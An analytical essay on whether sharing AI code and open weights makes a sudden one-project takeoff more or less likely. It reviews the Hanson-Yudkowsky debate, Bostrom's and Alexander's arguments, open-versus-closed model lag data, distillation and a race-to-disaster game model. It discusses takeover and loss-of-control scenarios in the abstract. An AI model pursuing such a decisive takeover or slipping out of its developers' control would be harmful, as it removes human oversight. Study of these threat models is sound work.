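Hanson and Yudkowsky were both partly right about how AI would develop. The field did converge, as almost all leading language models use variants of the design that Google published in 2017. This helped DeepSeek's methods spread to Moonshot and Alibaba. Hanson was wrong to prefer hand-written knowledge, because today's models learn mostly from raw text. But he also told Yudkowsky that an AI would have to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage", which is a fair description of training on billions of pages that people wrote.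 Yudkowsky was right that developers can't easily move a piece of knowledge from one model into a differently designed one. Instead, they copy the training method or start from a complete set of open weights.

### Can a factory do without the rest of the economy?

The same disagreement came up over nanotechnology. In *Total Nano Domination* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that a company can only speed up the work it does for itself. Engelbart could improve his software, but he depended on other companies for chips and electricity. A molecular factory that built its own solar cells and took its materials from the environment would have "swallowed" its supply chain, so every improvement to the factory would make the next one easier.

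Suppose 100 groups are working on self-copying nanotechnology and one succeeds a week before the others. Yudkowsky gave two reasons to doubt that this group could take over the world in that week, even though Robert Freitas had calculated that some kinds of self-copying machine could spread across the Earth in two days.

The winner would still need something useful to build. Weapons and surveillance systems take a lot of design work, and a week might not be nearly enough. But he noted that somebody might already have published complete, tested designs for weapons that the new machines could make. Open designs would then help the first owner of a private factory dominate everyone else.

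The other reason was that a machine can make some of its own parts without making all of them. One country's machines might make 90% of their own parts while another's made 99%, so no country would suddenly gain the whole ability while its rivals had none. The RepRap printer is a small-scale example, since it made its plastic parts but not its motors. Yudkowsky therefore accepted that nanotechnology might develop gradually across many countries. He thought Drexler had been too optimistic about debugging, because Drexler assumed that a faulty part would fail visibly, immediately and without affecting anything else.

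Hanson answered with an older essay, *Dreams of Autarky* (1999), in which he had argued that people who imagine the future expect small groups to be unrealistically self-sufficient (autarky means doing without outside trade). People could live in independent colonies in Antarctica or under the sea more easily than in space, but hardly anyone wants to. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson reposted his criticism of Drexler's factory, which would need to handle its own quality control, waste and errors. He thought this would take much better AI than anyone had. He accepted that small isolated groups were becoming more capable, but argued that groups that trade were improving too and remained far ahead.

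In the comments, Hanson added that highly automated factories might still buy parts from each other, with each group automating certain steps of production. Yudkowsky replied that an ordinary computer does most calculations on its own chips, even though it could cheaply send them to specialised machines elsewhere, and that a nanofactory might work the same way. Hanson answered that computing and manufacturing are probably each well adapted to present conditions, and he doubted that anyone knew how those conditions would change. Neither could settle the question, which depends on whether a general-purpose nanofactory would be nearly as good as specialised ones. If it were only half as efficient, its owner might still prefer to trade, unless they wanted independence for military reasons.

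### When would sharing change the outcome?

Yudkowsky thought that even if nanotechnology arrived gradually, a later technology could give one group a sudden advantage. His example was *uploads*, computer simulations of human brains. Suppose fast nanotechnological computers already exist, and one country's uploads can do research a day before anyone else's. If the uploads think 10,000 times as fast as people, they do about a year's work in the first hour. If they use that work to reach 100,000 times human speed, they do more than ten years' work in the next hour.

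The country could publish its methods to let others keep up, but it would have to trust all of them not to hide an improvement. A hidden improvement that made uploads ten times faster could become decisive within a day.

Hanson, who was more interested in uploads than in other kinds of AI, accepted part of this argument. He thought the group that made the last breakthrough in simulating brains could gain enormous wealth if computers were already cheap by then. If computers were still expensive, uploads would replace workers gradually as costs fell. Yudkowsky agreed that uploads running at a hundredth of human speed would give no special advantage. Both therefore thought a sudden lead was more likely if a new discovery came when there was a lot of unused computing power to run it on.

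In the comments on another post, Yudkowsky distinguished three kinds of technology by what happens when projects share their progress.

| How the technology develops | Without sharing | With sharing | Yudkowsky's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly smoothly | No project dominates | No project dominates | None given |
| Somewhat steeply | One project pulls ahead through compound growth | The leader controls only a small part of total progress | Probably nanotechnology |
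| With sudden jumps, or with progress that is hard to share | One project can take over | One project can still take over | AI |

Sharing determines the outcome only in the middle row. Where progress comes in jumps, a project can share everything until one more discovery gives it an overwhelming advantage. A project might also quietly leave the sharing agreement, keep reading what others publish, and build up private improvements.

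Hanson wanted much stronger evidence before putting AI in the last row. He warned that people can turn any technology into a "total tech war" by expecting one. If each side believes its rivals want complete victory, neither will share, and their race becomes as dangerous as they feared. He preferred to let rivals buy shares in each other, so everyone would gain something whoever won. This could help even if companies kept their research secret, but it would not prevent the danger that worried Yudkowsky most, an AI that its own developers could not control.

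### Alexander's careless developer

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander applied the question of takeoff speed to OpenAI in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). OpenAI had just announced that it would share its work with everyone. Sam Altman, one of its founders, argued that many AIs could restrain an occasional bad actor, much as a mostly decent population can restrain its criminals. He thought it more dangerous for one person to own an AI far more powerful than anything else.

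Alexander replied with a story about two researchers. Dr. Good will test an AI until confident that it is safe, while Dr. Amoral wants to finish first. If Dr. Good publishes the basic principles before testing, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch on an AI immediately, so the most careless developer in the world would set the pace for everyone.

The argument depends on four premises:

1. AI goes from weak to overwhelmingly powerful too quickly for people to react.
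2. Developers need a long period of testing to make a powerful AI do what they intend.
3. A careless developer can build the AI once somebody publishes the ideas behind it.
4. A careful developer would have a good chance of finishing first if nobody published.

Alexander agreed that openness made sense if takeoff was slow. There would then probably be many AIs of similar ability, and people would have time to correct them. Altman's defence could work in that case, but in a fast takeoff the first powerful AI would have no equals to contain it.

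Alexander used evolution to argue for a fast takeoff. It took about 20 million years to get from cows with sharp horns to human ancestors with sharp spears, but only tens of thousands to get from spears to nuclear weapons. A small improvement in intelligence can therefore make an enormous difference. He suggested that once programmers had a basic working design, they might reach human intelligence by changing one line of code to simulate more neurons. Developers have improved AI a great deal by making models larger, but this requires more chips, electricity and data as well as a change to the code.

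Alexander doubted that a careful developer would finish first. People in the field had told him that competition was intensifying, and he worried that OpenAI had chosen openness out of desperation, to help a careful group catch up with careless ones. Secrecy protects a careless developer's lead if that developer is already ahead.

He also had to compare the dangers of sharing with those of a monopoly. He noted that Microsoft had failed to dominate the internet, and that governments can break up companies that become too powerful. These points are reassuring only if the takeoff is slow enough for a government to act. In a fast takeoff, he thought rule by one company would be much less bad than human extinction. People who think permanent rule by one company would be nearly as bad, or that extinction is much less likely, could accept his other premises and still favour openness.

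Alexander later withdrew the premise that published ideas are enough. In his 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he wrote that he and other critics had imagined algorithms that "could simply leak" because they did not yet understand how much computing power AI would need. On that assumption, anyone with an open model could have become a leading developer. He now thinks users of open models can run them but not improve on them, and he is neutral about whether companies should release weights.

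"Not improve on them" is too strong, since many people fine-tune open models for particular tasks. But fine-tuning is much cheaper than building a better general model, so his broader point holds. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had given a similar warning that included hardware in a 2016 email, which the programmer Simon Willison later quoted.

### Chips and the last idea

Bostrom's paper on openness describes two opposing effects of sharing software. Developers can't gain an advantage from better code if everyone has the same software, but computing power then matters more. A company with 100,000 chips can run 100 times as many copies of a shared AI as a university with 1,000. This favours governments and large companies, which are already powerful.

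The other effect helps small groups. If developers have published everything needed for a powerful AI except one idea, and that idea would work on ordinary hardware, a small group could find it. Its chance of doing so would be roughly proportional to its size, because it wouldn't need to repeat the earlier research. In closed development, it would have to make every discovery itself, and a larger group would have a more than proportional advantage.

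As an invented example, take a group of 80 researchers and a group of 20, all equally talented. The next discovery comes from the small group with a probability of 20%. If only one idea is missing, the small group therefore has a 20% chance of winning. Now suppose that both groups work in secret and each must make three discoveries on its own. One of them must finish by the fifth discovery overall, so the small group wins only if it makes at least three of those five. The probability of that is

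10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

or about 6%. The small group's chance falls quickly as the number of discoveries increases.

| Discoveries needed | Small group's chance in secret development | Small group's chance if everyone shares all but the last discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 5.8% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.16% | 20% |

In this example, sharing makes the winner harder to predict but doesn't prevent one project from winning. Twenty independent researchers would have the same combined chance as the group of 20, so a careful large laboratory might lose to a researcher nobody was watching. If the winner keeps the last idea secret and can develop it quickly enough, there could be a local takeoff even though almost all of the research was open.

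The two effects can also interact. If the university with 1,000 chips finds the missing idea and the idea leaks after 100 days, the company with 100,000 chips can repeat all the university's work in one day. This assumes that research progresses in proportion to the number of AI copies doing it. In reality, extra copies would help less and less because some experiments have to wait for the results of others, so the company might need longer. A small group would still have to gain a decisive advantage before its secret got out.

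### Which premises fit the AI industry now?

The industry of 2025 and 2026 fits Bostrom's argument about hardware better than his argument about the last idea. Developers now train their best models with about as much computing power as they can afford, and Altman said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Yudkowsky had instead expected that the world would already have powerful enough hardware but nobody would know how to program it. Developers today have less spare hardware on which to use a new idea, which makes a sudden lead less likely by the reasoning that Hanson and Yudkowsky shared.

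Sharing doesn't rule out a local takeoff, in which one project pulls far ahead. After training a model, a company can use the same chips to run many copies of it, and those copies could all work on AI research. A better algorithm also makes every existing chip more useful. The owners of the largest computing centres would benefit most from both, so they are the most likely to achieve a local takeoff.

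DeepSeek shows that a smaller company can still compete. It trained V3 on about 2,000 Nvidia chips and put the cost of the final training run at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. But 2,000 advanced chips are far more than an amateur or most universities can afford. Good ideas seem to reduce the computing power a follower needs, without making it unimportant.

AI companies also don't fit Yudkowsky's picture of a factory that makes everything it needs. They buy chips that other companies design and manufacture, and those manufacturers depend on suppliers in several countries. Hanson's argument about trade therefore works well for computing power, but it is weaker for software, because a company can improve its algorithms on chips it already has.

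AI companies use their own models in research, as Yudkowsky expected. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a coding agent based on its Gemini models. AlphaEvolve found a faster way to do one of the calculations in Gemini's training, which shortened the training by 1%. This feedback loop ran inside one company, but the gain was tiny. Current systems probably contribute more.

Yudkowsky proposed a test for the chip-maker Intel that can help judge how strong such a loop is. He asked whether giving Intel much more or much less computing power would change its progress enormously or only slightly. The equivalent for an AI company would be to take away its models and see how much its research slowed, but nobody outside the companies can run this experiment. The rough estimate by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that Yudkowsky's main premise is probably not yet true, although it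 has become more plausible.

Yudkowsky's 2008 expectation that improvements would be too hard to transfer fits current AI development less well. Developers use similar designs and can adopt each other's methods when they learn about them. The main obstacle to transfer is now secrecy. This makes AI seem closer than he expected to the middle row of his table, where sharing can change the outcome.

However, the leaders don't share equally with everyone else. A commenter on Hanson's blog anticipated this when discussing *Dreams of Autarky*, worrying less about isolated groups than about companies like Google, which use the rest of the world's ideas but keep many of their own improvements private. Hanson argues that a group that trades will beat one that doesn't, but this doesn't rule out a company pulling ahead by receiving ideas freely and giving few back. Openness among followers can help them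 keep up, but it can't limit the leader's advantage unless the leader's discoveries also reach them.

Those discoveries do get out, as employees change jobs and competitors learn from new products what is possible. Whether they get out soon enough depends on the speed of the takeoff. Astral Codex Ten puts the best open models about six months behind the closed leaders. If capability, on some agreed measure, doubled once a year, a six-month lag would leave the leader about 1.4 times ahead. If it doubled every month, the leader would be 64 times ahead. A delay that hardly matters now could therefore allow a local takeoff later, even if the lag never grew beyond six months.

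## How closely do open AI models follow the leading closed ones?

To find out how far an open model trails, analysts take its score on a test and look for the first closed model that did at least as well. The lag is the time between the two releases. The GitHub user yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, defines it as

lag = *D* − *T*

where *D* is the open model's release date and *T* is the earliest date on which any closed model reached the same score.

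Moonshot AI's open model Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is produced by the research organisation Epoch AI. Among closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 had fallen just short of that in 2025, with 150.0 and 149.7, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, had already scored higher, with 153.5. Kimi K2.6 therefore lagged by 153 days, or about five months.

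The dates are exact, but the scores are estimates. Epoch's error range for Kimi K2.6 is 148.4 to 159.3. If the true score were at the bottom of that range, GPT-5 would have matched it in August 2025, and the lag would be more than eight months. At the top, Kimi K2.6 would have beaten the score of GPT-5.4 Pro, one of the strongest closed models at the time. Both extremes are unlikely, but an error of a point or two can easily change a lag by months.

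The lag also grows between open-model releases. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 when it came out on 27 January 2026, a level that GPT-5 had passed almost six months earlier. The day before Kimi K2.6 appeared, GPT-5 was more than eight months old and K2.5 still hadn't matched it. Measuring the lag only on days when a better open model comes out therefore gives a shorter figure than averaging over every day.

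### Three months, or seven?

In October 2025 Epoch AI found that open models lagged the leading closed ones by an average of three months, or about 7 points on its index. In May 2026 it found that the lag had averaged four months, or 8 points, since January.

Four months probably understates the lag. Epoch AI compares the 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. A strict comparison of Epoch's scores also puts the two Kimi models more than four months behind. Analysts have to decide how close two scores must be to count as a match, and a more lenient rule produces a shorter estimate.

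The analysis by yaroslavvb uses a different index, from the company Artificial Analysis. It covers the 23 open models, out of 324, that beat every earlier open model. In June 2026, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched GPT-5.4 with a lag of 3.4 months. The shortest lag was 2.2 months and the longest was 9.8, for DeepSeek's V3 in December 2024. These are all release-day figures, so they too are on the short side.

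Open models lag further behind on tests of hacking ability. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares open and closed models on two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. The easiest need some technical background, and the hardest need more than ten years of experience in computer security. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model five months older.

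The other kind is a simulated attack on a whole network. In one simulation, a model has to complete 32 steps across about 20 computers, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. On average it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers these results weaker evidence than those from the short tasks, because it had fewer simulations and couldn't tell whether models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they couldn't sustain a long plan. Its researchers also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

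AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap on cyber tasks had narrowed. But a four-month lag can still mean a large difference in capability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2 and concluded that it was probably the best open model for cyber tasks at its release, but still "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models.

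Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, gives more recent figures. In October 2026, Epoch AI put Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on cyber tasks. In September, it found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

| Source and date | What the test covers | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
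| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Many abilities combined | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Many abilities combined | 4 months on average |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | Many abilities combined | 3.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attacks | Almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber tasks | 6–7 months |

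### Why the figures differ

Some of the difference probably arises because the general indexes combine well-known tests, and developers can train a model on similar problems until it does better on the tests than in ordinary use. Few developers are likely to have prepared for questions about IKEA furniture. The longer lag on that test fits this explanation, but it isn't strong evidence because the test used only 60 photographs of three pieces of furniture.

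Open models seem to lag further behind closed ones on long tasks than on short ones. AISI's two estimates of GLM-5.2's lag differ by almost three months, although both concern hacking. Weakness on long tasks matters for a takeoff because AI research consists largely of long projects in which one mistake can spoil weeks of work. An open model could answer single questions about machine learning almost as well as the leading closed model and still be much worse at running an experiment from start to finish.

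The lag also depends on when it is measured. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber ability in April 2026, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 had caught up only with models from before those jumps, and AISI warns that this result doesn't predict how soon open models will match them. After a big jump, the measured lag can keep growing for months, even as open models steadily improve, until one of them reaches the new level.

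Tests can also become too easy. Once the leader gets nearly everything right, its score can't rise much further, and followers appear to catch up even if the leader is still improving quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, has had difficulty measuring public models, and that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

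### Models that outsiders never see

All of these comparisons start from the day a company released its model, but its researchers may have been using it for months by then. For a takeoff driven by AI research, the best model inside the company matters more than the best one it has released.

The best public evidence about internal models comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and they learned of three unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, training ended in July for Model 2, August to September for Model 3, and September to October for Model 4.

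If Model 2 was better than anything Anthropic sold, Anthropic's staff would have had a better model than the public for at least three months by early November, when METR published its report. If open models were six months behind the public models, they would then have been more than nine months behind the model Anthropic's own researchers had. Open developers also use their models before releasing them, which would reduce this gap. Moonshot, for example, announced Kimi K3 before it released the weights.

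Including internal models also raises the estimated speed of progress. Anthropic had reported, with its model Haiku 5.5, that its models were improving 1.7 times as fast as before. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's estimate rose to 1.9 times, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8, when it included models that Anthropic had not released. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone could suggest a single jump with Mythos and otherwise steady progress, but that the internal models rule this out.

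METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though it considers that number very uncertain. Staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR gave this little weight because it came from informal polls and measured individual productivity rather than the company's progress. The underlying index also favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement.

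Outsiders can't verify much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes co-founder Sam McCandlish's explanation that publishing the details "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Anthropic evidently thinks its competitors don't yet know some of what is speeding up its research. METR also examined a report that Anthropic published in August and judged that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

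### A steady lag can hide a growing gap

If the leader speeds up and its followers don't, the lag can take a long time to reflect the change. Suppose a leader has 100 points, a follower has 94, and both have been gaining one point a month, so the follower is six months behind. The leader then doubles its speed to two points a month, roughly the change METR estimates for Anthropic, while the follower continues at one.

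| Months after the leader speeds up | Leader | Follower | Gap in points | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 94 | 6 | 6 months |
| 6 | 112 | 100 | 12 | 6 months |
| 12 | 124 | 106 | 18 | 9 months |
| 24 | 148 | 118 | 30 | 15 months |

For the first six months after the leader speeds up, the lag doesn't change, because the follower is still passing levels the leader reached before then. The gap in points doubles in that time. Anyone watching for a local takeoff should therefore look at the gap as well as the lag, and preferably at the leader's internal models.

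Nobody knows whether this is happening. The cyber lags AISI reported were shorter in 2026 than in 2025, and Epoch's second estimate of the general lag was only a month longer than its first, though the two used different periods. But we would expect similar figures early on even if the leader had doubled its speed. Followers might speed up too, since they can use AI in their own research.

### Learning from closed models

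A closed company can keep its methods secret and still teach its competitors something each time its model answers a question. In *distillation*, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A developer that owns both can have the student copy the probability that the teacher gives to each possible next word, which carries more information than the word the teacher finally picks. Outsiders usually see only the finished text, so they work more crudely:

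1. They write a large number of questions and tasks.
2. They collect the teacher's answers.
3. They throw out the bad answers, for instance by running any code to see if it works.
4. They fine-tune the student on the rest.

This saves the student's developer a lot of expensive searching for solutions. A model that learns by trial and error may attempt a hard problem hundreds of times before it succeeds, whereas a student can start from the teacher's successful attempt. DeepSeek demonstrated this publicly in January 2025, when it fine-tuned smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples, most of them made with its own R1. The fine-tuned models were much better at mathematics than the originals.

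In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. It said they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges. Critics replied that Anthropic was in no position to complain, since it had itself downloaded pirated books for training and had agreed to pay their authors $1.5 billion. That argument about fairness doesn't settle whether the distillation happened. The allegation comes from a competitor and rests on account records that outsiders can't inspect.

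Even if Anthropic's numbers are right, they don't measure how much the three companies gained. If each exchange contained 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), 16 million exchanges would come to 80 billion tokens. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion, about 190 times as many. Distillation on that scale couldn't replace a model's basic training, but it could greatly reduce the cost of the final stages, in which a model learns to reason and use tools.

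A follower can distil only what it has access to. Leaders can block suspicious accounts or hide the model's reasoning, and nobody outside Anthropic can query Model 4. If distillation explains much of the short lag, the lag is short partly because the leaders sell their best models, and it could lengthen quickly if they stopped. Followers that had made most of their progress independently would be much less affected. The measurements don't show which is the case.

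### Could anyone with the weights run a takeoff?

A group that downloads a model gets help with its work, but not a laboratory. Nathan Lambert makes a similar point in an essay on Claude Mythos, summarised by the website 4o4-ai. He argues that critics of open models wrongly assume anyone with the weights can match the system's real performance, which also requires computing power and the software tools around the model.

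These models are cheap to run. AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens in each simulated attack, which cost about $85 with Opus 4.6. At the developers' advertised prices, the same work would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A group with a million dollars could pay for more than 20,000 such runs on GLM-5.2. Using a weaker model would cost even less, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the leaders' performance within a year or less.

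Training a new model is another matter. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train Kimi K2.5. An Nvidia H200 chip can do roughly 10¹⁵ a second at the precision often used in training, and developers typically get about 40% of that in practice. The eight chips that hold one copy of a trillion-parameter model would therefore need

5.8 × 10²⁴ ÷ (8 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁹ seconds

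or about 57 years. With 2,000 chips, about as many as DeepSeek used for V3, the same training would take just under three months. Closed models can require far more. Epoch's estimates, which it labels speculative, are 11 times as much computing for GPT-5 and 86 times as much for xAI's Grok 4.

| Model | Estimated training calculations | Time on 8 H200 chips | Time on 2,000 H200 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
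| Kimi K2.5 (open) | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 57 years | 2.8 months |
| GPT-5 (closed) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 650 years | 2.6 years |
| Grok 4 (closed) | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 5,000 years | 20 years |

These figures cover a single successful training run. Before that, researchers have to test their ideas, usually by training many smaller models. If a group had 20,000 AI researchers but only eight chips, nearly all the researchers would be waiting to run an experiment, so the group's research would hardly speed up.

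Open weights save their users the first training run, and anyone who wants a better model can start from there. That makes them most valuable to organisations that own a lot of chips but have no leading model, such as cloud companies, large technology firms and some governments. If an open model became good enough to do AI research mostly by itself, those organisations could start a takeoff of their own, but a university or a group of hobbyists probably couldn't. Open weights would therefore spread the takeoff from a few companies to perhaps dozens of chip owners.

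### The scenarios that leave open models out

Several well-known forecasts of a fast takeoff barely mention open models. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, follows one American and one Chinese AI project. An essay posted soon after it came out, *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models...*, criticizes the scenario for using the term "open source" only once, in passing. The essay assumes that open models are about a year behind. On that assumption, an AI that alarms its own developers in early 2028 would have a public equivalent in early 2029, which anybody could run without safeguards. The scenario continues until 2030 but doesn't address this possibility.

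The essay also criticises Leopold Aschenbrenner, who did discuss open models in *Situational Awareness*. He expected them to fall further behind because leading companies had stopped publishing their discoveries. He has been wrong so far on the public figures, since every estimate from 2026 puts open models well under a year behind. He may still prove right about internal models.

One commenter on the essay thought open models might matter even more than its author did. Developers had copied OpenAI's reasoning models within months, sometimes on tiny budgets. In one case, $4,500 of extra training made a very small open model competitive with leading ones at high-school mathematics, although it remained terrible at everything else. The commenter worried that a single good paper might show how to turn an existing mid-sized model into a weak form of general AI. That would be Bostrom's case of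 the last missing idea, and such a paper would remove most of the protection that expensive chips provide. The $4,500 training run is a long way from this, because it improved one narrow skill that larger models already had.

Kokotajlo appears to have answered the complaint in the comments. He accepted that a minor laboratory might release an equivalent of the scenario's February 2027 model in 2028. But by then, he argued, the leader would have an "army of superintelligences" working in the economy and the military that could find and stop most groups that misused the older model. He thought a year's lag during an intelligence explosion was long enough to make a follower irrelevant, but said he wasn't confident of this and it depended on the speed of the takeoff.

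The reply is consistent with the rest of his scenario, but it depends on more than a fast takeoff. The leader's AIs must also do what their owners want, and the owners must use them to police everyone else. The takeoff must also put the leader far ahead before open models can do AI research on their own. At the pace METR estimates, Anthropic makes about as much progress in six months as it used to make in a year. That is a large advantage over a follower six months behind, but it wouldn't make the follower irrelevant. Leaving open models out is therefore reasonable only if progress becomes much faster than it was in October 2026.

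## Does openness take away the leader's chance to slow down?

A developer that is well ahead of its rivals can use part of its lead to make its system safer. Bostrom argues that openness would shrink this lead, because developers who share the same code and algorithms differ mainly in their computing power and data. He gives this effect more weight than any effect of openness on the speed of AI progress.

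### Pausing, and accepting a weaker system

Bostrom is concerned here with the *control problem*, how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend. Some of that work may have to wait until a system is nearly finished, because the right controls could depend on its details. In his example, designing, building and testing the controls takes six months after the rest of the AI is complete. A leader with a year's head start probably has time for this, but one that is only two months ahead is likely to lose its place to somebody less careful if it stops, and may lose its influence over what happens next.

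The number of rivals matters as well as how far behind they are. Suppose each developer near the front has a 5% chance of being willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards. With three developers, the chance that at least one is willing is about 14%. With 20, it is about 64%. Twenty developers would also find it harder to agree on a joint delay.

A close race also removes the option of using a safe system that performs worse. Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. On 100,000 chips, it would do only as much work as the unsafe version on 1,000. A company with a hundred times as much hardware as anyone else could use the safe version and still keep up, even if all the software were public, but a company whose rivals had similar hardware would fall far behind. Bostrom thinks the leader might only have to accept the slower system temporarily, until researchers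 found a more efficient safe method or the leader had helped to arrange a worldwide ban on the unsafe kind.

Openness could also reduce the time a leader needs for safety work. Developers get frequent feedback on what their AI can do, but much less on whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about safety. Bostrom suggests that outsiders with access to the system might correct this. If their help cut the six months of safety work to four, a shorter lead would be enough. But he also expects researchers to share most safety work anyway, in which case more openness would mainly speed up other AI work.

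All of this assumes that the leader would use its time well. A long lead does little for safety if the leader uses it to build a stronger system.

### Rivals who expect a share of the gains

Bostrom describes how openness could instead reduce the pressure to rush. Developers rush partly because they fear what they would lose if somebody else finished first. If they expected to share fully in the benefits whoever won, they would have less reason to put speed before safety and would find it easier to cooperate. Openness today could create that expectation if it became a firm habit among researchers, or if companies made promises they could not easily withdraw.

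*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, analyses a more conditional kind of sharing. In its model, the leading country shares some of its technical discoveries in exchange for the lagging country's agreement not to pursue one kind of technology. Such a pact can sometimes be self-enforcing, because both countries do better by keeping it. When the rewards for coming first are high, whether the pact works depends on how far ahead the leader is.

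The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a similar bargain, in which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and receive help with civilian nuclear power. Such a bargain requires the leader to have something left to offer, and a developer that has already published everything has nothing to withhold from a rival that breaks the agreement. Stafford and Trager's argument supports sharing with conditions, though Bostrom's argument about goodwill may support general openness.

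### Does it help to know how far ahead everyone is?

Bostrom had helped to build a mathematical model of a risky race a few years earlier. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. The race works as follows:

1. Each team has a capability, *c*, which is a random number between 0 and *μ*.
2. Each team chooses how much effort to put into safety, *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety).
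3. A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is *enmity*. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number *μ* is how much ability matters relative to risk-taking. When *μ* is small, a team can easily overtake a more capable rival by skipping precautions.

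Armstrong and colleagues calculate how much safety each team would choose as its best response to the others. They compare three situations: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows every team's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams.

| Enmity (*e*) | Importance of capability (*μ*) | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everyone's |
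|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The percentages depend on invented inputs, so only the comparisons between them are informative. The race is always safest when teams know nothing. It is often more dangerous when every team also knows about the others than when each knows only about itself, but it can be safer when enmity is low and ability matters little.

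When teams know each other's capabilities, a leader that is far ahead can be careful without much risk of losing, but a leader with a rival just behind it will cut its precautions, and so will the rival. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the most risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When capability matters a lot, all the teams being weak is less likely than two being close together.

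This result concerns openness about capabilities, which is separate from openness about code. A company could publish accurate measurements of its best internal model without revealing how it works, or release one model's weights without disclosing a much stronger model that only its staff can use. A rule requiring companies to report their progress would increase the danger Armstrong and colleagues describe, even if every company kept its methods secret.

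### Where shared code enters the model

Armstrong and colleagues don't include the sharing of code, but their model shows how it could matter. Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability and the leader is ahead by *Δ*. To win, the team in second place would have to choose a safety level lower than the leader's by at least *Δ*. It would then succeed with a probability of at most *s* − *Δ*, where *s* is the leader's safety level. If it accepts defeat instead, its expected value is (1 − *e*)*s*. Cutting corners doesn't pay as long as

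*s* ≤ *Δ*/*e*

So the leader can safely raise its precautions to *Δ*/*e* at most. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.5, it chooses a safety level of 0.5. If shared code cut the lead to 0.1, the leader would choose 0.1, and the chance of disaster would rise from 50% to 90%. This is a numerical example of Bostrom's argument about close races.

Shared code might also let more teams compete. With an enmity of 1, *μ* equal to 2 and public knowledge of capabilities, the chance of disaster is 42% with two teams and 67% with five. Extra teams always increase the danger when capabilities are public. When each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can reduce the danger if capability matters a lot, because a larger field is more likely to include a very capable team that wins without taking risks.

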